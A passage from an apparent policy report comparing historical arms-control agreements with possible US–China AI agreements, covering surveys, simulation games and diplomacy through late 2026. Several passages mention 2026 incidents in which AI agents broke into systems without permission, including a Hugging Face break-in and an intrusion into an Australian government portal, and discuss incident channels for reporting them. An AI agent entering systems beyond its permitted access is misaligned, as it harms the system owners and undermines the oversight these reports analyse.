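Verification was difficult, but the value Nixon and Kissinger placed on MIRVs better explains the failure to limit them. Satellites can't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so a limit on deployed MIRVs would have needed inspectors. But test flights can be watched from abroad, so a ban on testing would have been fairly easy to monitor if the two sides had agreed on it before either finished its tests. In 1970, the Americans offered a ban that depended on inspections in the Soviet Union, which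 the Soviets would not accept. The Soviets offered a ban that still allowed testing, which would have let them catch up. Each proposal protected the position of the side that made it, and the United States completed its tests in the meantime.

SALT I supports the sorting explanation but also shows its weakness. Nixon agreed to limit what he was willing to stop building and left out the weapon he hoped to win with. But leaving it out had a drawback, because money and talent moved to the uncontrolled technology. A cap on training compute could likewise push developers towards better algorithms and heavier use of finished models.

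### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical work. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it to Western intelligence services.

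Weak verification best explains how the violation could go on for so long, since observers outside the country probably could not have told a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. The motive, according to Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, was to keep up with the Americans. Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal, but Alibek said that he and his colleagues never believed it and assumed the work was continuing in secret. They still thought their rival was racing after it had publicly decided to stop, because no one could check that decision either.

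This case is directly relevant to red lines for AI. A country can easily promise not to build a certain kind of system when nobody can inspect its laboratories, and such an agreement may leave the side that keeps its word worse off than no agreement. The Soviet Union had to hide only research and a number of factories with a plausible civilian purpose, not a large arsenal.

### Japan and the naval limits

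The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the major powers' battleships. The United States and Britain could each keep five tons of battleship for every three that Japan kept. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio because he thought Japan would lose a building race against American industry. Many of his officers believed that a fleet of that size could not win a war against the United States, and they resented both the treaty and the admirals who supported it.

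The treaty's Japanese opponents gained influence after an agreement in 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed that agreement through, and naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932. By the time Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave, supporters of arms control within the navy had lost their influence. The limits ended two years later, and Japan then built the largest battleships in the world.

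Japan left the treaty mainly because different people had come to power in Tokyo. The constitution stayed the same, so this wasn't strictly a change of regime, but it had much the same effect on the agreement. Verification played only a small part. Japan exceeded the tonnage limits on some cruisers, but nobody can hide a battleship for long, and the government left openly after giving the required notice. Belief in the battleship's value can't be the main explanation either, because Katō and his opponents shared it in 1922.

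Two years' notice gave Britain and the United States time to plan. In AI, two years is about three to four times the current American lead, so a government that suspected its rival of preparing to withdraw might not wait for the notice period to end. A treaty that froze American and Chinese compute at today's levels would also fix a much more unequal ratio than the one Japanese officers found humiliating.

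### Cyber theft and unanswered calls

The United States and China have a short, mixed record of such agreements with each other. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. They did not mention ordinary spying on governments, which both intended to continue. The commitment restricted behaviour but included no inspections and no agreed way to decide who was behind an attack.

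The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups it linked to China had fallen sharply, but the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the commitment. By then, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi would soon begin reorganising the armed forces. The United States also threatened sanctions in the weeks before the summit. Some of the remaining hackers may have become harder to detect. In December 2018, the United States charged two men with a long campaign of theft from technology companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, which Beijing denied.

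China probably complied only partly and for a limited time, and the threat of punishment probably influenced it at least as much as the promise did. The public evidence comes almost entirely from American companies and prosecutors, so it can't show how much theft went undetected. The two governments reached the agreement while they were competing hard over technology, and relations worsened before the Americans declared it broken. A similar ban on break-ins by AI agents would need an agreed way to trace an agent to its operator, which the 2015 commitment lacked.

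Emergency communication between the two countries has gone worse. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. In the first hours, Chinese officials did not take calls from their American counterparts, although the two presidents had had a direct line since 1998. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China declined Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe.

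Analysts usually give two reasons for this behaviour. Chinese officials may be unable to say anything until the top leadership settles on a position, which takes longer than a crisis allows. Beijing also tends to treat military contact as a sign of good relations and to withdraw it when it thinks Washington has behaved badly, whereas American officials most want a line of communication when relations are at their worst.

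Neither reason has much to do with racing, since nobody in Beijing thought that answering the telephone would make China lose a technological lead. The calls therefore complicate the sorting explanation, which predicts that an agreement will be easy if it slows neither country down. Even when a hotline is easy to install, a government may not answer it if picking up implies blame. An AI incident channel would face this problem more often than the 1963 hotline did, since a government would use it mainly to report its own failures or to accuse the other side.

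### Nuclear limits after New START

China has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. It has long said that the United States and Russia, which have far more warheads, should make deep cuts first. Independent estimates put China's arsenal at roughly 600 warheads in 2025, and the number is growing quickly. China is reluctant for the same reason Khrushchev refused inspectors. A country with a few hundred missiles risks more by showing a rival where they are than a country with thousands does. A cap would also be hard to agree on, because equal ceilings would allow China to build up to the American level, while a freeze at present numbers would make its inferiority permanent.

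The United States and Russia lost their last treaty limit on nuclear weapons when New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty, negotiated in 2010, allowed each of them 1,550 deployed warheads, with about 3,500 more in reserve, according to RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). Russia had suspended its participation three years before the treaty expired, during the war in Ukraine, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* notes that it continued to respect the limits. The suspension ended the treaty's inspections and data exchanges, so each side relied on its own intelligence for those three years.

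In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. Trump said this sounded "like a good idea" but never formally replied, The Moscow Times (2026) reports, and in January he told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires." On the day the treaty expired, he called it badly negotiated and said it was being "grossly violated", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that his administration says it wants a new agreement and talks that include China as well as Russia. If Beijing holds to its position, that condition could rule out an agreement for years.

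The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says there is no treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. This slightly oversimplifies the history, because the SALT I freeze lapsed in 1977 and its successor never took effect, though the superpowers kept roughly within the agreed numbers for most of the following decade. In February, negotiators reportedly considered similarly observing the New START limits informally, but neither president had approved the idea and it was unclear whether it would include verification. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cites reports that the two governments would work on a follow-on agreement, but judges that both seem poised to deploy more weapons.

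Hours after the cap expired, the Pentagon announced that the United States and Russia would restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021. Reviving talks while letting a weapons limit lapse fits the sorting explanation, and it also fits the mirror view, on which the two governments were simply adjusting to a worse relationship. Trump defended his decision by saying that he could get a better deal, not that the United States had to win a nuclear race.

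### How far these cases transfer to AI

Governments owned the bomb projects of the 1940s and could order them to stop. Private companies build frontier AI, so Washington and Beijing would first have to bind their own developers, some of which would lobby against a treaty and move work abroad if they could. Private ownership might also help a little, because companies publish more than weapons laboratories did, compete for staff who talk about their work, and in a few cases have asked for a slowdown.

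The difference in civilian value is more serious, though not absolute. In 1946, many people expected atomic energy to supply cheap electricity and new medicines, so American planners rejected a simple ban in favour of an authority that would develop the technology. But those benefits had not yet arrived, and very few people would have lost anything if reactors had come later. AI already earns large sums and is used in ordinary offices, so a cap would immediately hurt voters and investors.

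AI also changes faster than missiles did. SALT I was out of date within a few years because it left one technical improvement uncontrolled, and AI developers make improvements of various kinds every few months. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead. Chips can be counted, which is why most proposals for a limit depend on them.

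Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI that may matter more than speed. Once a country is sure it can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security. Nixon and Brezhnev could therefore accept rough equality, since neither would gain much from a few hundred more launchers. AI's military value has no obvious point at which it levels off, and a government that expects each advance to be useful will find it harder to decide how much is enough. If leaders came to believe there was such a point, the 1972 cases would become much better guides.

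Some of their other contrasts, written in 2021, are now dated. They describe AI as more open than nuclear technology, but the leading American companies now keep their best models private. They also note that after Hiroshima everyone knew what an atomic bomb does, while the dangers of AI could seem theoretical. The agent break-ins of 2026 have made loss of control easier to picture, but they did too little harm to change a government's priorities as Hiroshima did, and even Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement.

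The cases are few and not independent. Most involve the same two countries, and the negotiators of each treaty had learned from the last. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation and recommend studying how the participants reasoned rather than relying on the result. That advice also suits the other cases. They show that a dispute over which steps come first can wreck a deal, and that a country can hide a weapons programme under a ban without inspectors, but they do not show how likely either would be with AI.

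Historians also write mostly about agreements that were at least proposed. Rivals who never drafted one leave fewer documents, so any list of cases makes agreement look more common than it was. A list can also count a failure as a success. In the mid-1970s, the Biological Weapons Convention looked like one of the decade's best results because it banned a whole class of weapons and nobody outside the Soviet Union could prove that anyone was breaking it.

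## Opinion experiments and simulation games

Survey researchers can test whether talk of a race turns people against cooperation by describing the same rivalry in different words to similar groups of people and comparing their answers. Historians can't run this test on the talks of 1946, because they can't repeat them with calmer language.

### An experiment on race messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this in a 2018 survey experiment, run by the polling company YouGov and published by the Center for the Governance of AI (2019). YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and selected 2,000 of them to match the adult population. All 2,000 read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A randomly chosen control group read nothing else. Each of three other groups, of about 500 people, read one further message. The Center's *Appendix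 B* gives the wording.

The nationalist message said that some military and industry leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted an American security official's leaked memo, which said China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" had put it on a path to getting there first. The war-risk message warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, and that an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity message repeated the warning about accidents word for word, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking saying AI could be a disaster for civilisation or, if people managed it well, a force for good.

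Everyone then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on joint research and common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

| Extra message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
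|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The nationalist message, which comes close to a full statement of race framing, hardly changed people's opinions. Support for cooperation was about three percentage points lower than in the control group, which could easily be chance in groups of this size, and support for military investment did not rise. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports only one clear effect, which is that the war-risk message reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%".

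The 27% figure matches a relative fall in the average answer, while the share of people who agreed fell by only three points. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), the average dropped from about 0.61 to about 0.45, which is about 4% of the scale's full range. These averages count "don't know" as an average answer, as the researchers did.

Even this small effect may be luck. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents and had no effect, so the difference would have to come from the closing quotation. Testing three messages on two statements also makes six comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual test of statistical significance. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, which prevents some kinds of cherry-picking but does not correct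 for making several comparisons.

The experiment is weak evidence against the idea that race framing turns the public against cooperation. Its main limitation is that the control group also read about an arms race, so Zhang and Dafoe measured the effect of hearing more about a race, not of hearing about one at all. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest effect. The nationalist message could have lowered the average answer on cooperation by as much as a quarter of a point. The cooperation statement describes something like a testing agreement, so the experiment can't show whether race framing would reduce support for a cap on AI development but not for a hotline.

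A more reliable finding is that people did not treat arming and cooperating as alternatives. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.05 between wanting more military AI and wanting cooperation, so one answer barely predicted the other. Among those who had read the war-risk message, the correlation was −0.12, still weak. Kennedy in 1963 and Treasury Secretary Bessent in 2026 likewise combined competition with agreement.

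The experiment is eight years old and predates ChatGPT, the American chip controls and the agent break-ins of 2026. More recent surveys have mostly varied the policies on offer or the wording of the question, not whether people hear about a race. Two other surveys suggest that a rival's progress can change opinions. A Brookings Institution survey from 2018, cited by the Center for the Governance of AI, found divided views on using AI in warfare but more support if adversaries were developing it. America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, asked people in 2024 or earlier how fast the United States should develop AI, raised the threat of Chinese leadership, and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose, apparently by 14 percentage points, but only to 33%. Because the same people answered twice, some may have guessed which answer the pollster wanted.

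### Majorities for leading and for caution

American polls seem to show that the public wants to win the AI race but would also accept losing it. Much of this contradiction comes from how pollsters ask their questions.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 adults who rated the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) put a similar question to 3,488 adults in June 2026, with answers in words rather than numbers. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) summarises, without giving exact shares, a Change Research poll that asked voters to weigh leadership against safety. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had 1,007 likely voters choose between paired policies.

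| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of US leadership, 0–10 | 72% chose 6 or higher, and 37% chose 10 |
| Pew, June 2026 | Importance of US leadership, in words | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Keeping the lead and slowing China's AI | Majority in favour |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
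| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% for the ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% for the ban |

RAND calls its result a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win. But a rating of 6 out of 10 is mild support, and Pew's total would be 77% if it included people who thought leadership only somewhat important. The two polls may have found much the same opinion but used different cutoffs for support.

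Support for a temporary ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Of these policies, the ban is closest to a verifiable limit, since it would stop companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Advocates and opponents of such a limit could both quote this survey accurately. Most people evidently wanted some protection and accepted a ban when the pollster offered nothing milder.

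In a March 2025 Change Research survey, majorities supported both keeping the US lead in AI and stricter rules. Most people value both, and when they have to choose, more of them choose safety. But some of those who chose safety may have accepted "falling behind" because they thought it had already happened. In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 18% thought the two were level. More than half therefore believed the US had no lead, although the best estimates put it six to nine months ahead.

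The trade-off questions are also about whether the United States should accept rules that might let China pull ahead, whereas an agreement is supposed to restrain both countries. A voter who rejects American restraint could therefore still support mutual restraint, but only if they believed China would comply. In the New Majority poll, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. If that view is widespread, distrust could be a bigger obstacle to public support for a cap than the wish to win. Inspections might reduce that distrust, but the poll did not cover them.

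People who value American leadership don't necessarily want the United States to manage AI alone. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analysed other questions from the RAND survey, including whom people would trust most to manage and operate very capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies.

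The statistical model used by Sargent and colleagues separates the wish for American leadership from the fear of China. Based on its published coefficients, each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership raised the odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership by about 20%, while each extra point of importance given to American leadership raised them by about 7%. Sargent and colleagues did not test this difference directly, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the claim about the rival harms cooperation more than national ambition does. The survey also didn't say which countries would belong to the partnership, and many people may have pictured one with allies.

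The same ambiguity affects other surveys. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to judge policies that combined different features, and found that on average they preferred international to national regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26% opposed it. Neither result shows that people would accept Chinese inspectors in an American data centre.

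Several of these polls also come from organisations with a stake in the answer. The AI Policy Institute recruited its voters from online panels that people join by choice. An earlier poll by the institute, reported by TIME, found that large majorities in both parties were sceptical of racing ahead without domestic regulation. A campaign by creative workers, some of whose jobs AI threatens, commissioned the survey reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). The finding that voters value safety is fairly secure because pollsters with different interests and methods keep getting it, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

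### Opinion in China

Public data on Chinese opinion are much scarcer. In April 2024, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, whose graduates often become influential. In their *Survey* (2024), 60.7% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without US–China cooperation, and 25.7% agreed. Only 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, while 43% opposed it. They cite a 2023 American poll in which about 60% supported a pause on some kinds of AI development.

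The students apparently thought cooperation was necessary but did not want to slow down for it. This resembles the sorting explanation, but they need not have feared losing the race. Only 17% thought AI could threaten humanity, and 80% expected it to do more good than harm, so most may have seen little reason to pause, whatever they thought of the United States.

The students are not typical of people in China, and their answers may not be candid. They reached the survey through online forums open only to students at each university, and gave their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment. Corvino and Li warn that people in an authoritarian state may give the answers they think are safe. This risk is greatest for the question on cooperation, where most students agreed with their government's stated position. Students who believe cooperation is necessary might also still oppose a particular agreement.

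*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. In every country, support was lowest for weapons that kill without human control. A public red line against such weapons would therefore fit public opinion in both China and the United States, although governments would still have to agree on what counts as human control.

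Jungherr and colleagues' other main result was the opposite of what they had expected. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support military uses of it. The researchers suggest that some people see a dangerous technology as one their own country must have. The survey shows only an association, so it doesn't contradict the 2018 war-risk result. But it suggests that a warning about AI can strengthen the case for arming as well as the case for an agreement.

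### Intelligence Rising

Unlike survey respondents, players in a simulation game have to deal with the other side's reaction. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators learned from 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024.

In the standard version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and divides its research effort among technologies that lead step by step to "radically transformative AI". Teams commit before learning what the others have chosen, and they can keep their choices secret. A government could, for instance, publicly offer a safety pact and secretly order the theft of a rival's model on the same turn. The facilitator then decides what happens, using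 scores for each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. Each team has its own victory conditions, but some outcomes make everyone lose.

Good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate, and players found this hard. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players usually cooperated only after a government intervened, such as through a partnership between the American government and its companies or nationalisation in China. Even when players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common.

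Without cooperation, the companies usually sided with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. This is the preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman expect a race to provoke. But several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so there was no single winner. Players also regularly stole model weights and research secrets, which would make a long lead harder to keep. These results are only weak evidence against the winner-takes-all claim, because the game's rules largely determine how quickly a team can catch up.

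The facilitators came to see one kind of agreement as critical, a guarantee that both democratic and non-democratic governments would keep their autonomy whoever developed the technology first. Such a guarantee would address the fear behind race framing, that losing means submission. It would also be very hard to enforce, because nobody could make the winner keep its word.

How often players cooperated is uncertain. The facilitators filled in a form on the game's events, including how far agreements featured, for only 17 of the 43 games, and the rest of the evidence comes from memory. The three facilitators also helped design the game, ruled on players' moves and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

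The players were unrepresentative of both countries. Many belonged to groups already interested in AI risk, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is widespread. Of the in-person games, 21 were held in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. The facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching between presidents of different parties, so their portrayals of Chinese leaders are probably less reliable.

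Every game also began with a race already under way, just as everyone in the 2018 survey read that a race was beginning. So the games can show how people behave once they are competing, but not whether they would have cooperated more if the facilitator had described the same situation differently.

### Citizens, players and officials

Opinion experiments and simulation games are a poor guide to what Trump's or Xi's advisers would accept. Officials who negotiate have secret intelligence, answer for the consequences and worry about how the rival will interpret an offer. Survey respondents give up nothing by supporting cooperation, and players face no real consequences if they lose.

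Public opinion matters in Washington, where a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The polls make it less likely that voters would reject restraint outright, but they don't show that a president would feel free to choose it. Senators may listen more to military leaders, as they did on the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, or to companies that lobby against limits. A president may also overestimate how much voters care about winning. The link between public opinion and policy is weaker in China, where leaders don't face competitive national elections.

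A better experiment would recruit officials or legislative staff in both countries and give them the same facts about the rival's AI. Half would read a briefing that called the situation a race, and half would read one that didn't. Both groups would then rate their willingness to accept an incident channel, a red line, a testing agreement and a verifiable limit. If race framing blocks agreement in general, the first group should be less willing to accept all four. If it hinders some agreements more than others, that group should be less willing mainly on the limit. If it only reflects real stakes, the two groups should not differ.

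Governments may already have tried something similar in their exercises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that military universities and think tanks keep much of their wargaming knowledge private, so published games may not reflect much of what officials have learned.

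## What US–China diplomacy on AI has produced since 2023

Since November 2023, American and Chinese leaders have endorsed two red lines on AI, one of them apparently only in conversation, and promised to set up an incident channel. Treasury Secretary Bessent has also talked about exchanging test methods. None of this is a verifiable limit, and the two governments often describe the same meeting differently.

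| Meeting or speech | American account | Chinese account | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Government talks on the risks of advanced AI | A government dialogue on AI | Below the first step |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about China's misuse of AI | Objection to American restrictions | Below the first step |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Red line |
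| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI in the fact sheet | Xi later spoke of continuing a dialogue | Below the first step |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | An "AI" dialogue and incident channel | Incident channel, in principle |
| New York, 10 November 2026 | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices | None, as this was an American speech | Possible start of a testing agreement |
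| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | No autonomous AI in major military actions, according to Bessent | Cooperation on AI safety risks, with AI under human control | Red line, by word of mouth |

### California, Geneva and Lima

After Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, the White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, and Beijing listed an AI dialogue among the results. The two leaders did not promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported days before the meeting that they would. Two weeks before the summit, both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm.

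The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. Afterwards, the White House said its delegation had raised concerns about AI misuse, including by China, and the Chinese government said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

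Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in nearly the same words. The United States gave up very little, since its 2022 nuclear policy already promised to keep a human involved in such decisions. China had made no comparable public promise. Two months earlier, it had declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul.

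The Lima sentence is the clearest red line the two countries have, but it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government would violate it if a president ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles. The sentence also provides no way to check compliance.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi reached no AI agreement in 2025, when they fought a trade war and then suspended it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing lists commercial promises such as 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, along with new boards to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

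The two governments were also quarrelling over AI at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. A more hopeful analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credits the summit with moving AI into more practical strategic dialogue. The summit may have helped officials start talking, but the American text contained no measures for them to carry out.

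### Washington, September 2026

The incident channel appeared four months later, when Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's state visit. According to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the meeting was mainly trade talks, at which the two teams also discussed AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on setting up the channel.

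The resulting US and Chinese texts are almost identical. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents this alongside the Chinese version, which contains the same two commitments. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing promised it "in" November.

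The Chinese passage also uses "AI" throughout, despite the reported agreement to say "super intelligence". The choice of term matters little, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful when only one government reports an agreement.

Xi's remarks went beyond these commitments. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", and called for them to jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. The first point is hard to reconcile with American chip controls, so his general appeal for cooperation was also a complaint about American policy.

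According to CBS News, the summit also led the two governments to speed up work on military crisis communications. It produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

### What the incident channel still needs

Berkowitz points out that it was unclear in September which incidents would call for a warning or what each government would tell the other. Paul Triolo's three requirements (company reporting, a shared threshold and technical staff) are a useful checklist.

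The Trump administration has relied mainly on a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. CNA (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines for implementing it. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for controls that keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. None of the milestones announced that day requires a company to tell the government when those controls fail.

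A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. But it counts a loss of control over a model as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone, so many intrusions by AI agents would not qualify under that heading. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, but they apply more clearly to the victim of an attack than to a developer whose agent caused one.

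Without a national duty to report incidents, Washington might learn of one too late to warn anyone. ChinaTechNews.com dates the OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government portal to June, but the case became widely known only in September. A Chinese agency facing a similar intrusion would want to be told within hours.

The trigger thresholds that specialists suggested to VOA give different results when applied to the two best-known incidents of 2026, as the comparison below shows.

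| Possible trigger | Break-in at Hugging Face | Intrusion into Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters systems in the United States or China without permission (Triolo) | Yes | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan) | Probably not | No |
| An accident or unexpected behaviour during AI research (Melanie Sisson) | Yes | Probably |

Triolo's trigger would require Washington to tell Beijing when one American company's agents attacked another, which Washington might consider none of China's business. Chan's trigger would avoid that embarrassment, but the channel might then go unused until a hospital had already shut down. A low threshold would probably be more useful at first, because staff would practice on minor cases and a warning would be less likely to look like an admission of serious guilt.

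Sisson, of the Brookings Institution, treats deliberate attacks using AI as a separate category. A government that had ordered an attack wouldn't report it, so the victim would have to use the channel to ask for an explanation. She also thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems. The channel therefore needs rules for passing messages up to each country's leader as well as between the two governments.

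Triolo suggests that existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies could staff the line. In the US, CAISI already tests Chinese models and employs people who could understand a technical report. China's closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes formed in 2025, which is better placed to talk to foreign scientists than to give orders to Chinese companies. Staff in either country would need permission to confirm basic facts before their leaders had agreed on a position, which Chinese officials have lacked in past military crises.

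Triolo adds that the channel will last only if both governments protect the sensitive information it carries. A report detailed enough to help China block an attack might also teach Chinese hackers how to repeat it. The two governments could reduce this problem by first sending a notice with the time, the affected systems and whether the activity had stopped, and sharing the method later. The early notice would reveal much less than a test result or a data centre inspection.

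### Bessent's offer on testing

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

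This is the closest an American official has come in public to proposing a testing agreement with China, but it falls well short of one. Bessent described an expectation and did not commit American companies to any test, and exchanging practices would not oblige either side to share results. The offer was modest enough to be consistent with his warning, in the same speech, that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

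It also fits what Bucknall and colleagues recommend, since rivals can usually share methods more safely than findings. The easiest starting point might be tests of whether an agent stays out of systems it has no permission to enter. Both governments want that behaviour from their own companies' models, and the tests need not reveal how well a model writes attack code.

### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

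Six days after Bessent's speech, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. The rule further restricts China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

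Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue and is discussing shared dangers with He Lifeng, was also closely involved in the rule that helped to restrict China's supply of compute. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report carried by Mint, attributes the rule's direction and drafting to Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council.

The timing was not unusual. Washington had tightened chip controls about four weeks before the California summit of 2023 and again about two weeks after the Lima meeting of 2024. In all three cases, the leaders still made a modest statement about AI despite the controls, although the controls took up much of the meeting in Geneva.

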